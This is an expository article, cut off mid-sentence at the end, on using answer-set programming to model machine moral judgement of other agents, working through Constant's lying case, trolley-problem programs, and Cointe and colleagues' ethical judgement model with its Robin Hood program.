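# Answer-set programming for machine moral judgement of other agents

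## What it means for a program to judge another agent

Answer-set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a separate program, the solver, computes which sets of conclusions they support. Companies have used ASP to route phone calls and to configure railway safety systems, as Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis recount in *Answer set programming and agents*. Since 2007, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, have used ASP to write moral theories as programs. Since about 2016, some have also used it to let one artificial agent assess what another has done. In this literature, an agent is any system that has information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Most of the work consists of formal models and small worked examples, so we can learn more from it about what a machine's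 moral judgement could look like than about how well it would work in practice.

An old case, which Benjamin Constant raised against Immanuel Kant's ban on lying, shows what such a judgement involves. Ana is hiding in Ben's house from Carl, who means to kill her. Carl knocks and asks where she is. Ben tells him that she has left town. A software agent that works with Ben learns of this reply and has to form a view of it. It faces four questions:

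1. What should I do if someone asks me the same thing?
2. Was Ben's reply wrong?
3. Is Ben to blame?
4. How should I treat Ben from now on?

These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse in the simplest version of the story, where they all have comfortable answers. Suppose Ben had mistaken Carl for Ana's brother and told him the truth. Giving her away would have been wrong in that situation, yet few people would blame Ben, who had no reason to suspect anything. Or suppose Ben had no idea that Ana was in danger and lied to Carl out of spite. The lie saved her, so a rule that excuses life-saving lies would excuse it, but Ben deserves no credit for the rescue and perhaps some blame for the spite. To decide whether an agent is blameworthy, and not just whether its act was wrong in the situation, we need to know what it believed, what else it could have done, and how difficult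 or harmful the alternatives were. How to treat Ben afterwards doesn't depend only on blame, since an agent might sensibly keep its secrets from him if he is blameless but easily deceived.

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give a practical reason for judging other agents: to decide whether to collaborate with them or punish them. They define judgement as the ability to pick out the most satisfying option under a set of ethical principles, "for ourselves or someone else". This definition covers what to do and whether an act was wrong, but not whether the agent is to blame. Their example program comes close to judging blame, because its verdict on one agent changes from unethical to ethical when the judging agent reasons from the judged agent's beliefs instead of its own.

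### A moral rule as a program

Here is the rule "lying is wrong unless it saves a life", together with what the judging agent has heard about Ben's reply.

```
lie(reply).
conceals(reply, ana).
saves_life(X) :- conceals(X, Y), hunted(Y).
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not saves_life(X).
-wrong(X) :- lie(X), saves_life(X).
```

The first two lines are facts: the reply was a lie, and it concealed Ana. The other three are rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the third line makes an act life-saving if it conceals somebody whom a killer is hunting. The head of a rule is to the left of the sign and the body is to the right. Capitalized words are variables, which stand for anything the program names. Everything moral about the program lies in how the programmer connected the words, because the solver doesn't use their meanings. Replacing `lie` with `p17` throughout would give the same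 result.

Before it looks for conclusions, the solver replaces the variables with names in every possible way. Potassco's *Basics*, the beginner's guide to the solver clingo, explains this step, which is called grounding. In this program, the only version of each rule that matters is the one in which `X` is the reply and `Y` is Ana.

The program contains two kinds of negation. Default negation is written `not`, and `not saves_life(reply)` holds when the program cannot derive that the reply saves a life. Strong negation is written with a minus sign, and `-wrong(reply)` holds only when a rule or fact derives that the reply is not wrong. Early logic programs had only default negation, and *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added strong negation.

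### Checking a verdict by hand

Default negation creates a circle. To know whether `not saves_life(reply)` holds, one must know the full set of conclusions, and the full set of conclusions depends on whether it holds. The way out is to guess a set and then test it. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming: A Primer*, set out the test, which uses a simplified program known as the Gelfond–Lifschitz reduct. Call the program without variables *P* and the guessed set *S*. Two steps produce the reduct, *P*<sup>*S*</sup>:

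1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not c` where `c` is in *S*.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the rules that are left.

The reduct contains no `not`, so it has exactly one smallest set of conclusions. Starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears produces this set. If it equals *S*, then *S* is an answer set (an older name is stable model). A set that contains both a statement and its strong negation cannot be an answer set.

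Try the guess that the reply was wrong:

*S* = { `lie(reply)`, `conceals(reply, ana)`, `wrong(reply)` }

Since `saves_life(reply)` is not in *S*, the first step deletes nothing. The second step shortens the `wrong` rule to `wrong(reply) :- lie(reply)`. The two facts hold, the shortened rule gives `wrong(reply)`, and the `saves_life` rule gives nothing, because nothing in the program establishes that anyone is hunting Ana. The result is *S*, so *S* is an answer set.

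A guess more favourable to the agent fails. Let *S* contain the two facts plus `saves_life(reply)` and `-wrong(reply)`. The first step now deletes the `wrong` rule, but nothing that remains can derive `saves_life(reply)`, because the program has no evidence of a rescue. The rules therefore return only the two facts, which do not match *S*.

Every conclusion in an answer set needs a derivation that isn't circular, so two accusations that support only each other are left out. Suppose a program's only rules are that an agent's act is wrong if others distrust the agent, and that others distrust the agent if its act is wrong. Potassco presents the same pair of rules using plain letters, and their only answer set is empty.

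Next the judging agent learns about Carl and adds one fact to the program:

```
hunted(ana).
```

If *S* is the earlier answer set plus `hunted(ana)`, it no longer passes, because the rules now derive `saves_life(reply)`, which is not in *S*. The set that does pass contains the three facts plus `saves_life(reply)` and `-wrong(reply)`. With this guess, the reduct loses the `wrong` rule, the `saves_life` rule fires, and the last rule of the program derives `-wrong(reply)`. Adding one fact reversed the verdict without any change to the existing program.

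Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can force a reasoner to give up conclusions it has already drawn. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

### When a program leaves two verdicts open

The judging agent might have no idea whether Carl is a killer or a cousin. Take the original five lines, without the fact that someone is hunting Ana, and add two rules:

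```
hunted(ana) :- not safe(ana).
safe(ana) :- not hunted(ana).
```

Each of `hunted(ana)` and `safe(ana)` holds by default unless the other does. If we guess that someone is hunting Ana and that she is not safe, the reduct drops the rule for `safe(ana)` and turns the rule for `hunted(ana)` into a plain fact, and `-wrong(reply)` follows as before. If we guess instead that she is safe and not hunted, the reduct drops the rule for `hunted(ana)` and makes `safe(ana)` a fact, so the reply saves no life and `wrong(reply)` follows. In both cases, the rules derive exactly what we guessed. A guess with neither `hunted(ana)` nor `safe(ana)` fails because the rules then derive both, and a guess with both fails because the rules then derive neither. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, each a complete and coherent account of what happened on Ben's doorstep.

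Eiter and colleagues describe two standard policies for reaching a verdict when the accounts disagree. Cautious reasoning accepts only what holds in every answer set, which here is little more than that Ben lied. Brave reasoning accepts whatever holds in at least one answer set, so here it accepts both `wrong(reply)` and `-wrong(reply)`. The cautious policy looks much better for judging someone else, at least where a guilty verdict has consequences, but the semantics of ASP does not determine which policy to use.

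Three further constructs let a programmer add possibilities and rule them out. One is the choice rule, which has its head in curly brackets. The solver may include the head or leave it out, so the single line `{ hunted(ana) }.` has the same effect as the two rules above.

An integrity constraint is a rule without a head, and it forbids its body from holding. With the choice rule in place, add the fact `armed(carl)` and this constraint:

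```
:- armed(carl), not hunted(ana).
```

The constraint removes every answer set in which Carl is armed and nobody is hunting Ana, which leaves only the one in which Ben is cleared. A constraint can remove answer sets but cannot add conclusions to them.

A weak constraint ranks answer sets instead of removing them. Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*, the standard for the language of the ASP solver competitions, attach to each weak constraint a weight and a level. The solver adds up the weights of the weak constraints whose bodies hold, compares answer sets at the highest level first, and looks at lower levels only to break ties. With the choice rule but without the constraint about Carl's weapon, the line

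```
:~ wrong(X). [1@1, X]
```

puts a cost of 1, at level 1, on every act that comes out wrong, and so the best answer set is the one in which Ben saved a life. This gives Ben the benefit of the doubt. It is a crude way of doing it, though, since the solver is now picking the facts to suit the milder verdict, and it would do the same for any liar whose story nobody can check. Weak constraints are more at home where an agent compares its own options. A cost for deaths at level 2 and a cost for lies at level 1 mean that no number of avoided lies can make up for one extra death.

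Some programs have no answer set. The smallest is `p :- not p`, where assuming that `p` is false makes it true, and assuming that it is true removes its only support. A carelessly written moral code can also have none. If the `wrong` rule were simply `wrong(X) :- lie(X)`, a life-saving lie would be both wrong and not wrong, and the solver would return no judgement of Ben or of anything else in the program.

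### Who carries the burden of proof

In a program that judges people, the choice between the two negations determines what happens when the judging agent lacks information.

Eiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. An agent at a railway crossing can be programmed to walk if `not train_approaches` or if `-train_approaches`. With the first rule, it steps onto the rails whenever it has failed to notice a train. With the second, it waits until it can establish that no train is coming.

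The `wrong` rule above is of the first kind. It condemns Ben because the judging agent has not heard of Carl's plan, which is not Ben's fault. If `-saves_life(X)` replaces `not saves_life(X)`, the program condemns a lie only after deriving that the lie saved nobody. On the original facts it would then derive neither `wrong(reply)` nor `-wrong(reply)`, leaving the case undecided. Both versions are faithful readings of "lying is wrong unless it saves a life", which leaves open who has to prove the exception, so the programmer has to choose.

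*Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) distinguishes strong exceptions, which derive the opposite of the default conclusion, from weak exceptions, which only stop the default from applying. The last line of the program makes saving a life a strong exception. Without that line it would be a weak one, and the program would neither condemn Ben nor clear him. A weak exception may suit a lie told under threat, which one might hold back from condemning without wanting to declare it fine.

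### Why moral rules suit this kind of logic

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions, and that non-monotonic logics are therefore a natural way to express them. The argument is a good one, because people learn a rule such as "don't lie" first and discover its exceptions later. In classical logic, "every lie is wrong" and "this lie is not wrong" contradict each other, so each new exception means rewriting the general rule, and applying the rule means first proving that no exception holds. In ASP, the programmer can write `wrong(X) :- lie(X), not excused(X)` once and add a line for each new excuse as cases turn up.

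An agent that judges often would benefit from storing its verdicts and building on them later, but under answer-set semantics this can change what else it concludes. Eiter and colleagues give a program of four rules: `b :- not c`, `c :- not b`, `a :- not a` and `a :- b`. Its single answer set is {`a`, `b`}. If `a`, which the program had already derived, is added as a fact, a second answer set appears, {`a`, `c`}, and `b` no longer holds in all of them. This can happen only when conclusions depend on each other in a circle through `not`. The five-line program about Ben has no such circle, so an agent could safely store its verdicts.

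ASP differs from Prolog, the logic programming language of the 1970s, in how it handles rules. A Prolog user poses a query, and the system searches for a proof by working through the rules in the order they are written. Eiter and colleagues show a short program for reversing a list that stops terminating on some queries when two conditions in one rule are swapped, although its logical meaning is the same. In ASP the order of rules and conditions makes no difference, and the solver returns whole answer sets instead of a reply to one query. Dyoub and colleagues note that the two approaches coincide for programs without constraints and without circles through negation. ASP is useful when a situation supports more than one account, as with the two rules about Ana's safety, which would make an ordinary Prolog system loop forever. ASP can take longer to run, though this hardly matters for moral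 examples of a few dozen lines. Deciding whether a program without variables has any answer set is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### The good and the right

The rule about lying combines the ideas that lies are bad and that a bad act can still be the one to do. Cointe and colleagues separate these ideas using a distinction from moral philosophy. A theory of the good consists of moral values and moral rules, such as "Stealing is immoral", by which actions count as good or bad. A theory of the right consists of ethical principles, and an order among them, which pick out the action to take given the agent's morals, desires and abilities. In their example, a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket. The theft is still immoral by the theory of the good, but some philosophers would accept it by a theory of the right.

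In Ben's case the separation takes one extra line. Two rules replace the old `wrong` rule:

```
bad(X) :- lie(X).
wrong(X) :- bad(X), not saves_life(X).
```

Once the judging agent learns that someone is hunting Ana, `wrong(reply)` disappears from the answer set, while `bad(reply)` stays. The agent now judges that Ben's reply was bad but was still the right thing to do. A stricter judge, such as Kant, would keep the line that says lies are bad, remove the exception from the next line, and delete the rule that exempts life-saving lies. He and Ben would then share a theory of the good but differ in their theory of the right, and anyone comparing their programs could point to the lines on which they disagree.

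## The first moral programs, 2007 to 2015, judged acts and not agents

Moral reasoning in ASP began with *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007), which models Kant's case of a murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is. It presents three programs, one Aristotelian, one Kantian and one based on Constant's reply to Kant, all run on the solver Smodels. In each program, a person performs an action if that action is available, responds to the question asked and passes a moral test, and the programs differ only in the test.

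### Three tests for a lie

The Aristotelian test is `not unjust(A)`, so an action passes unless the program derives that it is unjust. That depends on how its worst consequence compares with the worst consequences of the alternatives. The comparison needs a set of values, which Ganascia supplies mostly by default. In shortened form, his rules are:

```
worse(lying, X) :- not better(lying, X).
worse(murder, X) :- not better(murder, X).
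better(X, X).
```

The program ranks a lie as worse than any act unless it can show that the lie is better, and it treats murder the same way. No rule ranks the two, so each comes out worse than the other. Circular rules, like the two about Ana's safety, then let the program treat either answer as just or unjust. In half of the answer sets the speaker lies, and in the other half he tells the truth and his friend dies. Adding the line `better(lying, murder)` removes every answer set in which he betrays his friend. Ganascia objects that the programmer has to add this preference by hand and that nothing in the program justifies it.

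Kant wanted to do without such rankings, so the Kantian program drops `worse`, `better` and `unjust`. An action passes if it follows the agent's maxim, the rule on which the agent acts. The solver guesses whether the speaker's maxim is to lie or to tell the truth, a rule copies that maxim to everyone else, and four more lines, also shortened here, check whether anyone is left to trust:

```
liar(P) :- maxim(P, lie).
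trusted(P) :- not liar(P).
ideal_world :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

Default negation makes people trustworthy until a rule shows that they lie. If the speaker adopts lying, everyone lies, nobody is trustworthy, and the constraint removes the answer set. He must therefore tell the truth, even to a murderer. (In print, the third rule has a `not` before its condition, which would reverse the verdict. The version here follows Ganascia's explanation that there must be at least one person to trust.)

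Ganascia also adds a man named Peter, who lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. No rule extends Peter's maxim to other people, so the only new conclusion is that Peter is untrustworthy. This is as close as the three programs come to judging somebody, and the result is odd because the program does not distinguish Peter, who lies only to save lives, from a swindler.

Constant held that one owes the truth only to those who deserve it. His program has to record who is listening, which Kant's does not, because Kant treated speech as a public act. Slightly simplified, the test is:

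```
principle(P, tell(P,Q,truth)) :- not undeserving(Q).
principle(P, tell(P,Q,lie)) :- undeserving(Q).
undeserving(Q) :- worst_consequence(tell(P,Q,truth), C),
                  worse(C, tell(P,Q,lie)).
```

Here `not` expresses the general duty, since everybody deserves the truth until the program derives otherwise. The murderer does not deserve it, and in every answer set the speaker lies. Ganascia stresses that the program reaches this result without a line that makes lying preferable to betraying a friend. But if the value rules carry over from the Aristotelian program, as his description implies, lying and murder are still each worse than the other. The last rule breaks the tie by checking only whether the murder is worse than the lie, not the reverse, so the program still contains the unjustified preference in a less visible place.

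### Choosing between scenarios

Ganascia writes the consequences of each answer into his programs as facts. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, whose work on machine morality also dates from 2007, wrote programs that try out each action and derive its consequences. They use abduction, which works back from an observation or a goal to hypotheses that would explain or achieve it. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* gives the example of a closed library, for which the program finds two explanations: it is the weekend, or it is a weekday and the librarians are on strike. In the moral programs, the hypotheses are actions.

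Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* applied this to the trolley problem, using a system named ACORDA. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and in each of six cases somebody can save them, but one other person will die as a result. Most people's verdicts, which the paper takes from Mikhail's work, differ from case to case. They fit the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a foreseen side effect of an act that leads to a greater good, but forbids harm as an intended means to that good.

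| Case | What the agent can do | Most people's verdict | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Divert the trolley to a side track where a man is standing | Permissible | Divert |
| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man into the trolley's path | Impermissible | Watch |
| Loop Track | Divert the trolley to a loop where a heavy man's body will slow it | Impermissible | Watch |
| Man-in-front | Divert the trolley to a track where a heavy object will slow it, with a man in front of the object | Permissible | Divert |
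| Drop Man | Drop a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path | Impermissible | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Collapse a footbridge into the trolley's path, with a man on it | Permissible | Collapse |

The program chooses in two stages. An integrity constraint first removes every scenario with an intentional killing. Preference rules then compare the remaining scenarios and discard those in which more people die. In the Bystander case, the constraint permits both watching and diverting, and the program chooses diverting because one person dies instead of five. In the Footbridge case, only watching is allowed. When Pereira and Saptawijaya put a heavy rock next to the man, the program chooses to push the rock.

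The program agrees with the majority in all six cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Pereira and Saptawijaya define an appropriate decision as one that conforms to the majority's, and they wrote the rules with the verdicts in front of them. In most of the cases, the rule that identifies an intentional killing is:

```
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) :- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

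This rule makes a killing intentional if the thing that stops the trolley is human. For the Bystander case, the programmers simply label the death unintentional. Neither rule refers to what the agent wants or expects. The experiment shows that a few rules can express the doctrine and apply it consistently to the cases people use to illustrate it.

In a longer version from 2011, Pereira and Saptawijaya take up a disagreement about the Loop Track. Most people condemn diverting the trolley there, but the philosopher Michael Otsuka reports that most moral philosophers find it permissible. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which lets an agent act *because* a harm will occur but not *in order that* it occur, would explain why. The man is already standing on the loop when the agent diverts the trolley. If the loop were empty and the agent pushed him onto it, the push's only purpose would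 be to have the trolley hit him. The program judges only the scenario that needs this push impermissible. To move from double to triple effect, the programmer replaces the definition of `intentional_killing` and describes the endings in more detail.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira later used a counterfactual to test whether a harm was a means, so the programmer no longer had to label it. If the agent would have failed to reach its goal without the harm, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible under double effect. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, the harm was a side effect.

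*Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) sets out three steps for evaluating a counterfactual. Abduction fixes the background circumstances that explain what happened. An intervention then changes the program so that the supposition holds, for instance that the trolley did not hit the man. Finally, prediction checks whether the supposed result follows in the changed program.

Saptawijaya and Pereira try the test on a foggy day. An agent diverts the trolley onto a side track that looks straight but is in fact a loop, with a heavy man standing on it. Two rules, shortened here, say how the five people can survive:

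```
saved :- track(straight), diverted.
saved :- track(loop), hit(Y), heavy(Y).
```

On a straight track, diverting the trolley is enough to save the five, so the man's death is a side effect and the act is permissible. When the fog lifts, the agent learns about the loop. Under the same test, the five would have died if the trolley had missed the man, so the act is impermissible. The agent can still defend its decision by pointing out that the act was permissible given what it knew at the time.

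That defence is close to the one a judge would need for Ben when he mistakes Carl for Ana's brother. But the program represents the agent's mistake with the rule `track(straight) :- foggy`, which makes the track straight whenever there is fog, so it cannot represent a track that loops while the agent believes it is straight. An agent looking back on its own decision can use one version of the facts at a time, before and after the fog, but someone judging that agent has to consider both versions at once. Saptawijaya and Pereira say they evaluate these counterfactuals from the perspective of the agent who acts, not of an observer.

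### Stable models and tabled Prolog

Only some of this work is ASP in the strict sense. *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) presents three systems: ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM. ACORDA is built on XSB Prolog but calls Smodels to compute stable models, one for each scenario. QUALM, which runs the counterfactual tests, relies on tabling in XSB Prolog. Tabling stores the answers to parts of a query for reuse. Probabilistic EPA uses Prolog for the decisions and Smodels for the probabilities.

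The counterfactual method uses the well-founded semantics, under which every program has exactly one model and a statement can be true, false or undefined. The rules about Ana's safety then have one model instead of two answer sets, and in that model both her danger and the wrongness of Ben's lie are undefined. Pereira and Saptawijaya choose this semantics partly because the system can answer a query using only the relevant rules, without checking that the whole program has a model. The disadvantage for judging others is that the competing accounts of what happened no longer appear as separate answer sets.

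### A jury and its evidence

One program from this period does judge a person. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, imagine a jury that knows only that a man died on the track and that a second man, Ian, was on the footbridge. The jury must decide whether Ian shoved the man intentionally, based on whether Ian was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. The programmers set the probability of an intentional shove at 0.97 if neither was the case and at 0.05 if both were. The program returns "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" above 0.95 and "not guilty" below 0.6. If the jury learns only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability is about 0.8 and the program returns no verdict, which Han and colleagues read as a call for more evidence. With no evidence on either point, their figures give 0.597, just low enough for a verdict of "not guilty".

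This is a step towards judging agents, because the verdict depends on Ian's intention, which the program infers from evidence. Still, the intention takes only two values. The program doesn't represent whether Ian knew about the five people, thought the man's body would stop the trolley, or believed that saving five justified killing one.

An agent also needs to use the probabilities carefully when it chooses what to do. In a version of the Bystander case by Han and colleagues, the five people may help each other off the track, and each of them has a 64% chance of dying if the agent does nothing. The program multiplies five deaths by the chance that all five die, which is 0.107, and gets about 0.5. This is less than the one death on the side track, so the program chooses to do nothing. But its figure leaves out every outcome in which some of the five die and others escape. When these are included,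 the expected number of deaths from doing nothing is 3.2.

### What these programs cannot say about Ben

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes using moral principles to decide whether an act is permissible from using them to assess how an agent went about deciding. An agent can do something permissible for bad reasons. Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect owes much of its appeal to a confusion between the two uses, in which we notice that the agent's intention was bad and conclude that the act was impermissible. Saptawijaya and Pereira discuss this distinction in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* and single out the first use as the interesting one for computation, although they allow that intentions sometimes affect permissibility.

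This omission matters when Constant's program is applied to Ben. Suppose again that Ben mistakes Carl for Ana's brother and tells him the truth. If the program contains the fact that the truth leads to murder, it derives that Ben should have lied. If the programmer deletes that fact because Ben didn't know it, the program derives that Ben was right, and it no longer represents the danger to Ana. Neither version can represent that Ben did the wrong thing but isn't to blame. The program also can't distinguish a Ben who lies to save Ana from one who lies out of spite, since it derives the same action for both. Better causal reasoning, such as the ASP model of causality that Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia built for trolley cases, would help to establish what Ben brought about, but the program would still need a way to represent his mistake about Carl.

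The programs also do not represent Ben's own moral theory. If he told the truth because he is a Kantian, his act is wrong under Constant's program and right under Kant's, but neither program records which theory he holds. Saptawijaya and Pereira come closest to representing an agent's own theory, in a story about a robot that has to rescue a princess from a castle guarded by a ninja and a giant spider. The robot's moral rules have names, so an update can switch them on and off. Under a utilitarian rule, which counts the robot's own chances of survival, it fights the ninja. The princess follows a rule against killing humans, so she forbids this. She then demands that the robot save her at any cost, and it dies fighting the spider. The robot and the princess hold different moral rules, but she uses hers only to give orders, and the program never derives her moral judgement of the robot.

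## The 2016 model of ethical judgement and its program

The programs of 2007 to 2015 could not represent Ben's mistake about Carl or the moral theory Ben holds. The ethical judgement process, a model by Cointe and colleagues, can represent both. It determines which actions would be right for an agent in a given situation, and it stores beliefs, desires, moral rules and ethical principles separately. A judging agent can run the same steps with its own beliefs and principles or with somebody else's. The model assumes a belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent, a common design in which an agent's information about the world and its goals determine what it sets out to do.

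### From a situation to the rightful actions

In symbols, the process is *EJP* = ⟨*AP*, *EP*, *GP*, *RP*, *O*⟩. The first four parts are processes for awareness, evaluation, goodness and rightness, which run in that order. The last part is a vocabulary of names for moral values, such as generosity, and moral valuations, such as "moral" and "immoral". In the model, all agents share this vocabulary, though they may disagree about which acts are generous.

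The awareness process, *AP* = ⟨*B*, *D*, *SA*⟩, contains the agent's beliefs *B*, its desires *D* and a function *SA* that updates both from the state of the world *W*:

*SA* : *W* → 2<sup>*B* ∪ *D*</sup>

The expression 2<sup>*X*</sup> stands for all the subsets of *X*, so the function returns some selection of beliefs and desires.

The evaluation process, *EP* = ⟨*A*, *A*<sub>d</sub>, *A*<sub>c</sub>, *DE*, *CE*⟩, sorts the available actions *A*. Each action has conditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and consequences. One function picks out the desirable actions *A*<sub>d</sub>, and the other picks out the feasible actions *A*<sub>c</sub>:

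*DE* : 2<sup>*D*</sup> × 2<sup>*A*</sup> → 2<sup>*A*<sub>d</sub></sup>

*CE* : 2<sup>*B*</sup> × 2<sup>*A*</sup> → 2<sup>*A*<sub>c</sub></sup>

The goodness process, *GP* = ⟨*VS*, *MR*, *A*<sub>m</sub>, *ME*⟩, holds the agent's theory of the good. Its function *ME* takes the beliefs, desires and actions, together with a set of value supports *VS* and a set of moral rules *MR*, and returns the moral actions *A*<sub>m</sub>.

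A value support has the form ⟨⟨*a*, *w*⟩, *v*⟩ and means that doing *a* in circumstances *w* promotes the value *v*. Cointe and colleagues give one for generosity and one for honesty:

⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩

It is generous to give to an agent one believes to be poor, and it is honest to tell an agent something one believes. Both judgements depend on what the acting agent believes, so an agent that passes on a falsehood in good faith is still honest. A value can have several supports. For example, honesty could also cover telling people what one believes when they believe something else, which would rule out lying by omission.

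A moral rule has the form ⟨*w*, ⟨*a*, *v*⟩, *m*⟩. It attaches the valuation *m* to an action, or to any action that promotes a value, in circumstances *w*. The underscore in these two examples means "anything":

⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

The first makes it immoral to kill a human, and the second makes it quite good to be honest with a liar. The same form covers the main families of moral theory. "Being generous is good" is a rule about a value, as in virtue ethics. A journalist's duty to refuse favours to advertisers is a rule about a specific action, as in deontological ethics, which judges conduct by duties and permissions. The French code of medical ethics' ban on acts likely to discredit the profession is a rule about results, as in consequentialist ethics.

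The moral actions need not be desirable or feasible. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, give the example of saving the world. They also show that one value can make the same action both moral and immoral. An agent that cares about the environment might hold that buying shares in a nuclear power producer helps to fight climate change but goes against the promotion of renewable energy. The agent then needs a theory of the right to decide what to do.

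That theory belongs to the rightness process, *RP* = ⟨*P*, ≽<sub>e</sub>, *A*<sub>r</sub>, *EE*, *J*⟩. Here *P* is a set of ethical principles, ≽<sub>e</sub> is the agent's order of preference among them, and *A*<sub>r</sub> is the set of rightful actions. A principle is a function that returns true (⊤) or false (⊥) for an action in a situation. The function *EE* applies every principle to the candidate actions and so fills in a table *E*, from which *J* selects the rightful actions by means of the preference order:

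*EE* : 2<sup>*A*<sub>d</sub></sup> × 2<sup>*A*<sub>c</sub></sup> × 2<sup>*A*<sub>m</sub></sup> × 2<sup>*P*</sup> → 2<sup>*E*</sup>

*J* : 2<sup>*E*</sup> × 2<sup>≽<sub>e</sub></sup> → 2<sup>*A*<sub>r</sub></sup>

### Three answers to Carl

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last step with Constant's case, adding that Carl threatens to kill Ben if he doesn't cooperate. Ben's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with Carl. He can tell the truth, which satisfies a moral rule and his desire. He can also lie or refuse to answer, and each of these satisfies a moral rule. He knows three principles:

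- P1: do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it.
- P2: avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Lie | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Refuse to answer | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

Ben prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. He compares the actions lexicographically, applying the most preferred principle first and using the next one only to break a tie. Lying fails P3, so it is ruled out. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both pass P3, but only refusing passes P2, so refusing to answer is the rightful action.

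Refusing is the only action that passes all three principles, so Ben would choose it under any preference order. This makes the example a weaker illustration of the order's effect than it seems. The order matters only without the tie-break, when Ben considers just his most preferred principle. With P3 first, he faces a dilemma between refusing and telling the truth, as Cointe and colleagues point out. With P2 first he must refuse, and with P1 first he may do anything.

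The result also depends heavily on the entries in the table, which the 2016 paper states without deriving. The most doubtful entry is the one that lets telling the truth pass P3. Double effect requires a serious enough reason for allowing the harm, so Ben's own safety would have to justify exposing Ana. In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues drop double effect from the example and keep two principles close to P1 and P2. Refusing to answer is still the rightful action, even though they now state explicitly that Carl will kill Ben in Ana's place if Ben refuses.

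A small change to a principle can reverse the outcome. *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents* (Bonnet, 2023) presents a version of the model in which the most preferred principle approves an action if it is possible, desirable and moral under at least one moral rule. The lecture doesn't apply this version to Ben, but on the 2016 description of his options, only telling the truth satisfies both a moral rule and his desire, so he would have to give Ana away.

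### The Robin Hood program

The ASP program that accompanies the model is about Robin Hood, who can give, steal, tax, court or wait. The programmers did not implement the function *SA*, so Robin's beliefs appear directly as facts. These include `poor(paul)`, `rich(prince_john)` and `-poor(robin_hood)`. Desires come next, with more readable variable names than in the original, as in the rules that follow:

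```
desireState(prince_john,rich,prince_john).
desirableAction(robin_hood,robin_hood,steal,Target) :- rich(Target),

agent(Target).
desirableAction(robin_hood,robin_hood,court,marian).
```

The first name in `desirableAction` is the agent who has the desire, and the second is the agent who would act. Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. Prince John wants to be rich, however that comes about.

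The evaluation process needs a description of each action. This is the one for giving, followed by the two rules that work out what is possible and what is desirable:

```
condition(give,Doer,Target) :- agent(Doer), agent(Target),
                               Doer!=Target, not poor(Doer).
consequence(give,Doer,Target,poor,Doer)   :- agent(Doer), agent(Target).
consequence(give,Doer,Target,rich,Target) :- agent(Doer), agent(Target).

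possibleAction(Doer,Act,Target) :- condition(Act,Doer,Target).
desirableAction(Wisher,Doer,Act,Target) :-
    desireState(Wisher,State,Who),
    consequence(Act,Doer,Target,State,Who).
```

An agent can give unless the program derives that the agent is poor. A gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor, since the program has no smaller amounts. The last rule derives that Prince John would like Robin, or anyone else, to give to him, because he desires to be rich.

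For Robin's theory of the good, Cointe and colleagues print three rules about generosity and one example of a moral rule, followed by two rules that collect the results:

```
generous(Doer,give,Target)   :- agent(Doer), agent(Target), Doer!=Target.
-generous(Doer,steal,Target) :- agent(Doer), agent(Target), Doer!=Target.
-generous(Doer,tax,Target)   :- agent(Doer), agent(Target), Doer!=Target.

moral(robin_hood,Doer,Act,Target) :- action(Act), poor(Target),
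                                     generous(Doer,Act,Target).

moralAction(Doer,Act,Target)  :- moral(Doer,Doer,Act,Target).
-moralAction(Doer,Act,Target) :- -moral(Doer,Doer,Act,Target).
```

In `moral`, the first name is the agent whose morals apply, and the second is the agent who acts. The program puts the recipient's poverty in the moral rule, whereas the formal definition puts it in the value support. Giving to Prince John is therefore generous in the program, but not moral. The program derives that giving to Paul is moral and that taxing him is immoral.

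These rules tie generosity to an action named `give`, so an agent who cancelled Paul's debts would not count as generous. The value supports in Bonnet's lecture avoid this by also recording the situation that an action leads to. Any action that leaves a poor agent no longer poor then promotes generosity.

The program has six ethical principles. The most demanding is `perfAct`, for a perfect act:

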